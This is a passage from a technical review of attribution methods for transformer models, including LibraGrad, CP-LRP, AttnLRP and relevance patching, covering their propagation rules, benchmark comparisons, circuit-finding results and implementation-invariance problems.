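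Mehri and colleagues measured the gap on 100 ImageNet photographs and seven vision models. With 50 steps, the IG scores missed the logit of the predicted class by 6.2 on average, compared with 8.3 for Gradient×Input. In a removal test on the large vision transformer ViT-L, IG improved on Gradient×Input by 6%, while repairing the gradients improved on it by 20%. IG can be erratic on language models. Edin and colleagues removed the highest-ranked tokens from yes-or-no questions and measured how far the prediction fell, which is called comprehensiveness. IG scored higher than Gradient×Input on Gemma-2 2B (0.51 against 0.09) but lower on Qwen-2.5 1.5B (0.00 against 0.27).

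### The repair, layer by layer

LibraGrad changes only the model's backward pass. In the table, square brackets mark a quantity that the backward pass treats as a constant.

| Step | Backward pass uses | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | $[\text{softmax}(QK^\top)] \, V$ | Credit flows only through the values |
| Activation function (GELU, SiLU) | $x \odot [\text{gate}(x)]$ | A line through the origin replaces the curve |
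| Two-branch gating (SwiGLU) | $\frac{1}{2}(u \odot v)$ | Each branch receives half of its usual gradient |
| LayerNorm | $(x - \text{mean}(x)) / [\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}]$ | The denominator no longer cancels the numerator |

SiLU is a gated function because it multiplies its input by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. At an input of 1, the gate and the output are both 0.731, but the gradient times the input is 0.928. Treating the gate as a constant restores 0.731, because it replaces the curve with a straight line that passes through the origin and meets the curve at that input. DecompX uses the same line.

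Whether the method halves or holds constant depends on whether both factors of a product are complete. If they are, any two shares that add up to 1 make the product complete, including 0.9 and 0.1. Completeness therefore doesn't require an equal split, and Mehri and colleagues choose one half each so that both branches keep some credit. The softmax weights and the reciprocal of the standard deviation are not complete, so halving would not work, and the method holds them constant and gives all the credit to the other factor.

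After these changes, each step behaves like a linear layer at the current input. The scores for the inputs and the biases then add up to the logit, and on the same 100 photographs the measured error was 0.0. The repaired pass takes no more computation than an ordinary one. In PyTorch, a widely used programming library, one call to `detach` makes a value a constant by stopping the gradient at that point.

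*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed half of this repair, which was to treat attention weights and normalisation denominators as constants in Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP). This version is now known as CP-LRP. The proposal built on the observation that Gradient×Input is itself a form of LRP. Multiplying the chain rule by the input values turns it into a propagation rule, which can be checked for conservation layer by layer. LayerNorm failed the check by exactly the factor $\varepsilon / (\sigma^2 + \varepsilon)$ derived above, and attention heads failed it by a term that depends on how the attention scores vary with the token vectors. In one of the paper's models, a handwritten-digit classifier, the sum of the Gradient×Input scores was lower when the output was higher.

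LRP researchers also had rules that match the other half of the LibraGrad repairs. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' list of LRP rules for transformers includes a constant gate for GELU and SiLU and an equal split for multiplicative gates. Gradient×Input with the LibraGrad repairs and LRP with these rules are therefore largely the same calculation. LibraGrad adds proofs for the whole set of operations and applies the repairs to other gradient methods, most of which improved across the vision models that Mehri and colleagues tried.

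### Which repairs matter

To find out, Mehri and colleagues switched the repairs off one at a time in EVA2-S, a small vision transformer with two-branch gating. They used FullGrad+, a variant that adds up the scores from every layer. They then removed image patches outright, starting with the most relevant, and recorded how often the model still gave its original prediction. The deletion score is 100 minus the area under the resulting curve, so higher is better. A random order scores 21.2. The last column measures how well the scores pick out the labelled object, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

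| Version | Deletion score | Change | Match with object |
|---|---|---|---|
| All repairs | 71.7 | | 79.4 |
| No activation repair | 71.6 | −0.3% | 79.3 |
| No bias terms | 71.5 | −0.3% | 79.2 |
| No gating repair | 67.0 | −6.6% | 71.1 |
| No attention repair | 65.2 | −9.1% | 72.2 |
| No attention or LayerNorm repair | 61.2 | −14.7% | 66.2 |
| No LayerNorm repair | 49.9 | −30.4% | 72.1 |
| No repairs | 48.0 | −33.0% | 51.5 |

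LayerNorm matters most, as the theory predicts, because nearly everything cancels in that step. Activation functions hardly matter. Mehri and colleagues attribute this to inputs far from zero, where the gate is nearly 0 or 1 and the curve is almost a straight line. For example, at an input of 5, SiLU returns 4.97, which is close to the slope times the input, 5.13.

Leaving out the bias terms breaks completeness but makes the results only 0.3% worse, so completeness can't be the only reason the repair works. Similarly, when Mehri and colleagues ran DecompX without its bias terms, the sum of its scores differed from the logit by 199 on average, far more than for IG, but DecompX still did better than IG in their deletion tests. The sum of the scores matters less than whether credit moves between the right tokens as it passes back through the layers.

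The oddest result is that repairing attention but not LayerNorm (49.9) is worse than repairing neither (61.2). A plausible explanation is that the two repairs depend on each other. Treating attention weights as constant stops the gradient through queries and keys, so all the credit must pass through the values. But the values are computed from a normalised vector, so most of their credit cancels at the unrepaired LayerNorm. The attention repair would then discard some information and restore nothing. This is a conjecture, and it doesn't explain the last column, where repairing only attention matches the object better (72.1) than repairing neither (66.2).

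In text models, the reversal is much weaker. Ali and colleagues started with texts made up entirely of "unknown" tokens, restored the real tokens in order of relevance, and measured how quickly the correct class gained probability. Most of the improvement over Gradient×Input again came from the LayerNorm repair. On long film reviews, Gradient×Input scored 0.920, the attention repair alone 0.911, the LayerNorm repair alone 0.935, and both together 0.939. On short film reviews, the scores in the same order were 0.847, 0.855, 0.907 and 0.908.

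The order of importance is not the same everywhere, though. Edin and colleagues built a related method called Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM). It also holds normalisation denominators constant, and it halves the gradient at every product, including the two products inside attention. These are its comprehensiveness scores on yes-or-no questions:

| Model | Full method | No constant denominator | No halving |
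|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.18 |

For the Gemma and Qwen models, the halving matters more than the normalisation. For Qwen, the constant denominator slightly lowers this score, but it helps on the companion test, which keeps only the highest-ranked tokens and checks whether the prediction holds. So the EVA2-S results are good evidence that the repairs interact, but they do not show which one a language model needs most.

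### What constant attention weights leave out

Suppose a model reads "The car is red. The bike is blue. The car's colour is" and one head at the last position attends to "red" because "car" appears in the final sentence. If an attribution method treats the attention weights as constants, it assigns the head's contribution entirely to the value vector of "red". Ali and colleagues point out that the query side of the head then receives zero relevance. The second "car" therefore gets no credit for directing attention to "red", even though replacing it with "bike" would change the answer. It can still receive credit through other parts of the model.

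DecompX loses the same information. The loss probably matters little for a sentiment classifier, where the words that carry the opinion also carry the values. It should matter more for lookup tasks, where the question determines where to look and the answer comes from elsewhere.

Restoring the ordinary gradient through the softmax does not solve the problem, because self-repair makes that gradient vanish for some of the most influential scores. Edin and colleagues compare this to a firing squad. If two soldiers fire and either shot would kill, holding back one changes nothing, so testing one soldier at a time makes both seem innocent. GIM therefore recomputes the softmax for the backward pass at a higher temperature, dividing the scores by 2 first to even out the weights.

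Three tokens with scores of 4, 4 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0 have weights of about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009. The gradient for the first token depends on the product of the first and third weights, which is 0.0045. At a temperature of 2, the third weight rises to 0.063 and the product to 0.030, so the first token gets noticeable credit.

GIM's higher temperature keeps the information that LibraGrad discards, but Edin and colleagues chose this technique by trial and error. It also assumes that any change to the input affects all the competing scores together, which they concede may not hold. The measured benefit is modest. On the yes-or-no questions, removing it from GIM lowered comprehensiveness from 0.59 to 0.53 for Gemma-2 2B and from 0.69 to 0.68 for LLaMA-3.2 1B, but raised it from 0.61 to 0.66 for Qwen-2.5 3B.

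### Ranking heads and layers

Researchers also use gradients to find the parts of a model that produce a certain behaviour. Activation patching finds these parts directly by running the model on one prompt, replacing one component's output with its output on a second prompt, and measuring the change in the target score. This takes a separate run for every component, so a common shortcut estimates the change by multiplying the difference between the two outputs by the gradient, which requires only one backward pass for all components.

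Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the shortcut on 100 pairs of prompts such as "Then, Tom and Anna went to the park. Tom gave a book to", where the model should continue with "Anna". For the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, the estimates had a correlation of 0.006 with the true effects, no better than guessing. Replacing the gradients with LRP coefficients based on the rules above raised the correlation to 0.956. This strongly supports the repair because the estimates were compared with measured effects, not with another explanation. Gains for the outputs of attention layers were smaller, and the researchers suggest that the treatment of attention needs more work.

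*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) reports a different failure. Ye trained small four-layer transformers to reverse or sort lists of integers, and tested them on longer lists than those in training. For each of the 20 components (16 heads and four feed-forward layers), Ye compared the size of the gradient with the accuracy lost when a constant average replaced the component's output. The rank correlation was 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting, and in one of the ten sorting models it was −0.18. Gradients overstated the importance of heads in the second layer and understated that of heads in the last.

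Redundancy appears to explain much of this, with components standing in for one another as the two soldiers do. Removing one overrated component from a sorting model lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing all of them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes this as a 14-fold difference. Some of the difference arises because the second figure covers several components, but three or four heads at 3.1 points each would account for only about 11 points.

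This also makes "overrated" a questionable label. When Ye removed the top two components of each kind from the sorting models, performance fell by 25.4 points without the overrated pair and by 13.9 without the underrated pair, although the results varied widely between models. The large gradients may have correctly reflected the overrated components' importance as a group, and removing components one at a time may have understated it. In the reversal models, however, removing the underrated pair lowered performance more, by 36.4 points compared with 10.1 for the overrated pair.

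Ye measured the gradient of the loss with respect to a component's weights, without multiplying it by any activation, so the result does not directly apply to attributions for words or patches. The repairs would not remove the difficulty, because holding the denominator constant corrects how credit passes through one step, but a single backward pass still estimates each component's effect with the others unchanged.

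## How does relevance propagation pass through an attention layer?

A gradient method follows the chain rule through an attention layer unless someone corrects it. In Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), the designer chooses a propagation rule for each operation. The epsilon rule from 2015 covers linear layers, but attention needed new rules for the softmax and for two matrix products in which both factors depend on the input.

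Early attempts to apply LRP to attention were unstable. Ding and colleagues applied it to a translation model with attention in 2017, and Voita and colleagues published a refined version in 2021. Both versions enforced strict conservation at the softmax, so all the relevance of the attention weights had to pass to the raw attention scores. Achtibat and colleagues explain that this fails because softmax gives a positive weight even to a token whose raw score is 0, and once that score has received relevance, the next step back divides by it. Suppose a score of 0 is the sum of 2 and −2 and receives a relevance of 0.5. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.000001, the epsilon rule assigns 1,000,000 to one term and −1,000,000 to the other.

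In a test of LLaMa 2-7b on a prompt about the 1922 Everest expedition, both treatments of the softmax produced relevances of up to 10¹⁵, and the heatmaps looked like random noise. With two later methods, CP-LRP and AttnLRP, the values stayed between −4 and 4.

### Shares from a straight-line approximation

The rules of AttnLRP all come from a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces an operation by a straight-line approximation around some reference point:

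$$f_j(x) = \sum_i J_{ji} x_i + \tilde{b}_j$$

Here $J_{ji}$ is the slope of output $j$ with respect to input $i$ at the reference point. The term $\tilde{b}_j$ collects whatever the slopes leave unexplained, including the approximation error. It works like the bias of a linear layer, so the epsilon rule carries over. If output $j$ has relevance $R_j$, input $i$ receives

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{J_{ji} x_i}{f_j(x)} R_j$$

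and the bias term receives the rest. An input that feeds several outputs adds up what it gets from each.

For each operation, we then choose where to measure the slopes and whether to leave the bias term's share of the relevance with the bias or redistribute it to the inputs. If we measure the slopes at the actual input and leave every bias term's share in place, we get ordinary Gradient×Input.

For LayerNorm, that combination is useless. Because of the cancellation described earlier, the bias term takes well over 99% of the relevance.

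### CP-LRP

CP-LRP (the letters stand for "conservative propagation"), which Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022, avoids both difficulties by holding attention weights and normalisation denominators constant. The weighted sum $o_j = \sum_i A_{ji} v_i$ is then an ordinary linear layer, and for each coordinate of the vectors the rule is

$$R(v_i) = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji} v_i}{o_j} R(o_j)$$

In LayerNorm, a constant denominator leaves only the subtraction of the mean. For a vector of $N$ numbers,

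$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i \, (\delta_{ij} - 1/N)}{x_j - \text{mean}(x)} R(y_j)$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. The constant itself drops out, because it scales the numerator and the denominator equally.

Holding the attention weights constant also removes the surplus relevance that Gradient×Input creates in attention heads. For inputs centred on zero, this surplus is twice the covariance between the raw attention scores and the token vectors, multiplied by the gradient. The model computes the scores from those same vectors, so the covariance is rarely zero.

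Ali and colleagues restored tokens to an empty text and also ran the reverse test, in which they replaced tokens with "unknown", starting with those of the smallest absolute relevance. They measured how far the logits moved, so lower scores were better. On short film reviews, a random order scored 3.97, Gradient×Input 2.10 and CP-LRP 1.56. They also ran the restoration test on a transformer that predicts whether a molecule will block a certain enzyme. There, Gradient×Input did only slightly better than a random order (0.646 against 0.624), while CP-LRP reached 0.707.

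They then used the method to look for bias in a DistilBERT model (a compact version of BERT) trained on film reviews. They computed the relevance of every personal name to the difference between the positive and negative logits. Male and female names had similar relevance distributions. But the names that contributed most to a "positive" prediction were mostly those of Western men, such as "lee" and "barry", while "chan" and "saddam hussein" were among those that contributed most to a "negative" one. CP-LRP separates each name's contribution from that of the surrounding words, which a simple correlation between names and ratings would not do. However, because it treats attention weights as fixed, it misses any effect a name has on where the model attends.

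### The rules of AttnLRP

AttnLRP, from 2024, sends relevance through the attention weights as well.

In a linear layer, the slopes equal the layer's weights at every point, so the expansion reduces to the epsilon rule. This rule assigns part of the relevance to the layer's own bias term.

**Activation functions.** An activation function takes one number and returns one number, so all the relevance passes to the input. Multiplying by a constant gate, as LibraGrad does, has the same effect.

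**Products.** As shown earlier, multiplying each factor of $f = uv$ by its slope gives $uv$, so the two credits add up to twice the output. The bias term is therefore $-uv$. Splitting it equally between the factors leaves each with $uv/2$, half the relevance. With $N$ factors, each gets $1/N$ of the relevance.

Achtibat and colleagues derive the same rule from Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. With a baseline of zero, a product stays at zero until its last factor is added. Each factor is last equally often, so all factors receive equal shares of the relevance.

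**Matrix products.** An entry of the attention output is a sum of products, $O_{jp} = \sum_i A_{ji} V_{ip}$. The epsilon rule first divides the relevance among the terms of the sum, and each term then splits its share equally between weight and value:

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2 \, O_{jp} + \varepsilon} R(O_{jp})$$

The formula for $V_{ip}$ is the same except that it sums over $j$. Ding and colleagues had applied the epsilon rule to each factor as if the other were fixed, which assigns the full relevance twice. The 2 in the denominator corrects this. The same rule applies to the product of queries and keys, and each branch of a gated feed-forward layer also gets half the relevance.

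**Softmax.** Write $a_i$ for the raw scores and $s_i$ for the resulting weights. The slope of $s_j$ is $s_j(1 - s_j)$ with respect to its own score and $-s_j s_i$ with respect to any other. Putting these slopes into the share formula and adding up over all outputs gives

$$R(a_i) = a_i \left( R(s_i) - s_i \sum_j R(s_j) \right)$$

Here the bias term keeps its share of the relevance. The argument is that softmax gives each of $N$ tokens a weight of $1/N$ even when all its inputs are zero, and that part of the output cannot be attributed to any score. The rule also removes the earlier instability, since a score of 0 now receives a relevance of 0.

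For the normalisation step alone, the expansion starts from zero instead of the actual input. After subtracting the mean, LayerNorm divides each number by a quantity that depends on all of them. At zero, the slope of output $j$ with respect to every input except input $j$ is zero, so output $j$ passes all its relevance to input $j$. This gives the same rule as CP-LRP, but derives it from the expansion.

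The two methods compare as follows:

| Operation | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | Epsilon rule | Epsilon rule |
| Normalisation | Constant denominator | Same result, from an expansion at zero |
| Attention weights × values | Everything to the values | Half to each |
| Softmax | Nothing passes | Slopes at the input, bias keeps its share |
| Queries × keys | Nothing arrives | Half to each |
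| Gated feed-forward layer | Not covered in 2022 | Half to each branch |

### One query over two keys

Suppose a single query attends to two tokens. The raw scores are ln 3 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The values are the scalars 4 and −4, so the output is 3 − 1 = 2. This output is the target score, so the relevance to propagate back through the layer is 2.

| | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
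|---|---|---|
| First value | 3 | 1.5 |
| Second value | −1 | −0.5 |
| First weight | 0 | 1.5 |
| Second weight | 0 | −0.5 |
| Total | 2 | 2 |

CP-LRP stops here and leaves all the relevance on the values. In AttnLRP, the attention weights have a total relevance of 1, which the method propagates back through the softmax. The first score receives ln 3 · (1.5 − 0.75 · 1), or about 0.82. The second score is zero, so it receives none, and the bias term absorbs the remaining 0.18. AttnLRP then splits the 0.82 equally between the query and the first key, giving each 0.41.

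The query now receives some relevance for directing attention to the first token. In the earlier example about a red car and a blue bike, this is how the second "car" can receive relevance for selecting "red". It is less clear how much relevance the query should receive. Setting it to zero would make both scores 0 and the weights equal, so the output would fall from 2 to 0. By that measure the query accounts for the whole output, while AttnLRP assigns it a relevance of 0.41 and CP-LRP assigns it 0.

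### Noise in vision transformers and the gamma rule

LRP with the epsilon rule in every linear layer gives clean attributions for language models but noisy ones for vision transformers (ViTs). Achtibat and colleagues hypothesize that text models are more robust because their inputs are discrete words.

Noise can build up where large contributions cancel. If a neuron adds 100 and −99, its output is 1. When a relevance of 1 arrives, the epsilon rule assigns 100 to one input and −99 to the other, and further layers can inflate these numbers again. The *gamma rule* dampens this by giving extra weight to contributions that have the same sign as the output. Let $z_{ij}$ be the contribution of input $i$ to neuron $j$, and let $z_{ij}^+$ be the same number if it is positive and 0 otherwise. When the neuron's output $z_j$ is positive,

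$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij} + \gamma z_{ij}^+}{z_j + \gamma \sum_k z_{kj}^+} R_j$$

When the output is negative, the rule strengthens the negative contributions instead. With a $\gamma$ of 0.25, the inputs in the example receive 4.8 and −3.8, which still add up to 1. A $\gamma$ of 0 gives the epsilon rule without its stabiliser, and a very large $\gamma$ removes opposing contributions. The drawback is that the rule shrinks real evidence against the target along with the noise.

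The best value depends on the model. Achtibat and colleagues compared many combinations of rules in perturbation tests and chose 0.25 for the convolution that turns image patches into vectors and 0.05 for most other linear layers. They kept the epsilon rule for the projections inside attention.

### The 2024 comparison

Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with a wide range of methods on four models. They measured faithfulness by ABPC, with zeros as the baseline. For ViT-B-16, an image classifier, they used 3,200 random ImageNet photographs. For LLaMa 2-7b, they used 4,000 samples for classifying film reviews and another 4,000 for predicting the next word of a Wikipedia article from its first 512 tokens.

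The other two models, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5-XL, were evaluated with the SQuAD v2 plausibility test described earlier, and only questions that the model answered correctly were counted. Top-1 accuracy is how often the highest-scoring token lay inside the marked answer. Mixtral tends to reply in full sentences, so the answer was located within each reply and the attributions for its tokens were added up.

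The methods compared included three that this report has not yet described. Grad-CAM, in the version used here, multiplies the last attention map by its gradient. AtMan suppresses attention to one token at a time and records the effect. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by blanking out random combinations of image regions. It used 2,000 samples per image, which required too much computation for the language models. The gradient-weighted rollout is a later form of Chefer's method that leaves out the relevance factor.

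| Method | ViT-B-16 (ABPC) | LLaMa 2, film reviews (ABPC) | LLaMa 2, Wikipedia (ABPC) | Mixtral (top-1 accuracy) | Flan-T5 (top-1 accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 | 0.25 | −2.22 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | −0.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
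| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| AtMan | 0.70 | −0.20 | 3.31 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | – | – | – | – |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| CP-LRP with gamma rule | 6.06 | – | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

AttnLRP is best or joint best in every column, but for different reasons. On the ViT, nearly all the improvement comes from the gamma rule, which raises CP-LRP from 2.53 to 6.06. Sending relevance through the attention weights adds only 0.13. Two larger ViTs show the same pattern. For standard vision models, Achtibat and colleagues recommend not propagating relevance through the softmax when speed matters.

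On the language models, the rules for attention matter more. Achtibat and colleagues started from CP-LRP and switched the rules one type of layer at a time. On Wikipedia, the new attention rules raised the score from 7.85 to 9.49, and the equal split in the gated feed-forward layers then raised it to 10.93, so almost half of the improvement came from the gated layers. Ali and colleagues had not dealt with gated layers, so the benchmark's version of CP-LRP used an extension that Achtibat and colleagues devised, in which one branch gets all the relevance. CP-LRP with an equal split at the gates would have been a stronger baseline.

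On Mixtral, the attention rules raised accuracy from 0.50 to 0.70, and the gate rule raised it to 0.78. The rest of the gain came from a rule for the layers that choose which expert sub-networks to use. These layers need a separate rule because they contain another softmax. The two methods score similarly on Flan-T5, which has neither gates nor experts in this comparison.

Tuning may also have influenced the results. The researchers tuned SmoothGrad, AtMan, the rollout methods and the gamma rule, but ran Integrated Gradients with a default of 20 steps. A second plausibility measure was the overlap between all positively scored tokens and the marked answer. On this measure, AttnLRP scored highest on Flan-T5 (0.84), but on Mixtral it scored 0.72, below AtMan's 0.83.

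A later comparison is less one-sided. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, used about 29,000 natural sentences in which the model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. They explained the difference between the two logits and checked whether the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens:

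| Model | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.688 | 0.775 |
| BERT large | 0.560 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.690 | 0.884 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.747 | 0.885 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.738 | 0.705 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.823 | 0.779 |

On GPT-2, CP-LRP did better than AttnLRP, and ALTI-Logit, which like CP-LRP holds attention weights constant, did better than both. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference between model families. Gated layers can't account for it, because neither BERT nor GPT-2 has them. The test assumes that a model relies on the grammatical subject, as a careful reader would, so it comes closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness. Still, the GPT-2 result is a reason not to assume that AttnLRP is the better choice for every language model.

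### What it costs

Removing tokens one at a time takes one forward pass per token, or 4,096 passes for a prompt that fills LLaMa 2's context window. LRP takes one forward and one backward pass, however long the prompt is.

LRP needs more memory than the perturbation method because its backward pass uses activations from the forward pass. Checkpointing, a common remedy, stores only some of these activations and recomputes the rest in a second forward pass, so memory use grows with the square root of the number of layers. Even so, when Achtibat and colleagues tried a 70-billion-parameter LLaMa 2 with a full context window on four 40-gigabyte processors, the perturbation method fitted into memory and LRP did not.

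AttnLRP originally needed special software that replaced the backward calculation of every layer. Arras and colleagues proved that a modified Gradient×Input gives the same scores. The softmax rule is exactly Gradient×Input applied to the softmax, so this step can use the ordinary gradient, but it also has the self-repair problem that Edin and colleagues described. For each product, the program computes half the result normally and adds the other half as a constant, which halves the gradient without changing the output. This version ran almost twice as fast on BERT and about 1.6 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B.

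### Relevance for inner neurons

LRP assigns relevance to every neuron it passes on its way to the input, so a single backward pass also ranks the neurons inside the model by their contribution to the target score.

Achtibat and colleagues tried this on Phi-1.5 with the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", which the model continues with "Arctic". One of the most relevant neurons was number 3948 in layer 17, the neuron for cold places and winter sport mentioned earlier. When active, each feed-forward neuron adds a fixed vector to the token's representation, and comparing this vector with the vocabulary shows which words the neuron promotes. Neuron 3948 promotes words including "freezing", "Arctic", "skiing" and "Rudolph".

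They then looked for neurons that lead the model to continue "Children love to eat sugar and" with "sweets", and found neuron 5687 in layer 18. When they switched off the cold neuron and strongly amplified the sweet one, the model wrote that ice bears live in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Amplifying a neuron for dryness changed the answer to "desert".

These edits confirm that the neurons can change the output in the expected direction, but they are weaker evidence that the relevance ranking is accurate. The candy-store edit changed two neurons at once, and strongly amplifying a neuron for sweetness might push the output towards sweets on many prompts, including those where the neuron had no relevance before.

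Relevance scores are also hard to compare across layers. In AttnLRP, the bias term of each softmax absorbs some relevance, so the total available to neurons can differ from layer to layer, and a relevance of 2 may not represent the same share in layer 3 as in layer 17. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, address this by assigning a share to every path that runs through one neuron per layer, with all shares adding up to 1. The relevance of any group of neurons is the total share of the paths that pass through it. As with conditional probabilities, one can also calculate what fraction of the relevance passing through one neuron also passes through another. Xiong and colleagues demonstrated the method on VGG16, an older image classifier without attention, so its value for transformers is still untested.

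### Finding circuits

Since 2025, researchers have used these rules to find *circuits*, small sets of components that together produce a particular behaviour. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' method, relevance patching (RelP), reached a correlation of 0.956 with measured effects on GPT-2 Large, one of its stronger results. On Qwen2-7B, the largest model they tried, RelP raised the correlation only from 0.471 to 0.622 for feed-forward layers and from 0.395 to 0.569 for attention outputs. They used no special rule for attention in any model, and it is unclear whether one would have helped.

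Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, applied RelP to individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They treated attention weights as constants, as CP-LRP does, and split relevance equally at the gates, as AttnLRP does. On sentences that require a singular or plural verb, they could fix all but about 200 feed-forward neurons at their average activation and still preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the correct form. Integrated Gradients needed more neurons for the same result, and ten backward passes instead of one.

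Many researchers had assumed that individual neurons were too hard to interpret, so they trained additional networks, such as sparse autoencoders, to break a model's activations into features that are easier to interpret. Arora and colleagues found that, with the better attribution method, circuits of plain neurons could be as small as circuits of such features.

They also traced how the chat version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. They then scaled each group's activations up or down. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state, which suggests that it works out "Texas" as an intermediate step. Scaling changed the top answer for every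 group except the one for the general idea of a state. In most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) explicitly treat relevance scores as hypotheses. They used RelP to rank neurons in Pythia-1b, a language model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. They then replaced the activations of sets of top-ranked neurons with their averages to test whether the model needs those neurons to choose the right verb form. They also swapped in the neurons' activations from a matching sentence, with "keys" in place of "key", to test whether the neurons can switch the verb from "is" to "are".

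The model learned subject-verb agreement within the first 2% of training, and its accuracy changed little afterwards, but the circuit kept changing. Fewer neurons carried the information, and a different attention head began moving it from the subject to the verb. By the end of training, Yao and colleagues could account for most of the agreement signal with 18 neurons and one attention head.

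## Where do the relevance rules rest on arbitrary choices or leave something out?

LRP assigns relevance one operation at a time, so its scores can depend on how a program divides a calculation into operations, even though the model's output does not. The 2017 paper that introduced Integrated Gradients (IG) gave an example of two equivalent networks that receive different LRP scores although they differ only in how they arrange their ReLU operations. Batch normalisation caused a similar problem in image classifiers, which researchers handled by merging each normalisation layer with the layer before it. Attention raises the problem again because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the input.

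### One product, several answers

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, proved that AttnLRP's rule for products violates implementation invariance. Their example is the function $y = x_1 x_2 x_3$ at the point (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. A program can multiply the first two numbers first or the last two first. In either case AttnLRP splits the relevance equally at each multiplication:

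| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, $(x_1 x_2) x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| AttnLRP, $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| AttnLRP, one product of three factors | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leave-one-out, zero baseline | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The third row applies the rule to all three factors at once. AttnLRP can therefore give three different attributions for the same function, depending on how the function is coded.

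Arras and colleagues proved that AttnLRP is equivalent to Gradient×Input with the gradient halved at every product, which explains the differences. Ordinary Gradient×Input gives 24 to each factor here, and AttnLRP halves that number once for each multiplication between the factor and the output.

In ordinary attention, the softmax between the two matrix products prevents a program from regrouping them. Linear attention drops the softmax, so a program can calculate the output as either $(QK^\top)V$ or $Q(K^\top V)$. The second order saves time on long inputs because it avoids comparing every token with every other token, but it also changes the explanation. With $(QK^\top)V$, half of the relevance goes to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys, whereas with $Q(K^\top V)$, half goes to the queries.

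You and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. They built two linear-attention networks with the same weights but different groupings, both 85% accurate. The two networks' AttnLRP maps had a correlation of 0.79. The correlation was 1.0 for IG and leave-one-out, as it has to be for methods that depend only on the function the network computes.

Although IG passed this test, its correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, while AttnLRP's was 0.07 for one network and −0.07 for the other. You et al. divided each map by its total before correlating, which may have lowered some of these averages. Dividing this way leaves the correlation unchanged if both totals are positive, but reverses its sign if only one is negative.

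They suggest treating larger pieces of the attention block as single units, much as the earlier fix merged batch normalisation with the neighbouring layer. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) instead defines a rule for each elementary tensor operation, so a fixed list of rules covers any architecture built from those operations. However, smaller units leave more places where the way the code is written can affect the scores.

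### Agreement with leave-one-out in BERT

You et al. then compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP on two BERT models fine-tuned to classify film reviews, one on short reviews from SST and the other on long reviews from IMDB. For leave-one-out, they masked one token at a time so that no other token could attend to it, and measured the change in the logit. They also removed tokens in order of relevance. The last column shows the gap between the least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first curves, so higher is better, as with ABPC.

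| Dataset | Method | Correlation with leave-one-out | Gap between curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| SST | Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| SST | AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| SST | CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| SST | Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| IMDB | Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| IMDB | Attention rollout | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| IMDB | AttnLRP | 0.25 | 6.36 |
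| IMDB | CP-LRP | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| IMDB | Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 3.14 |

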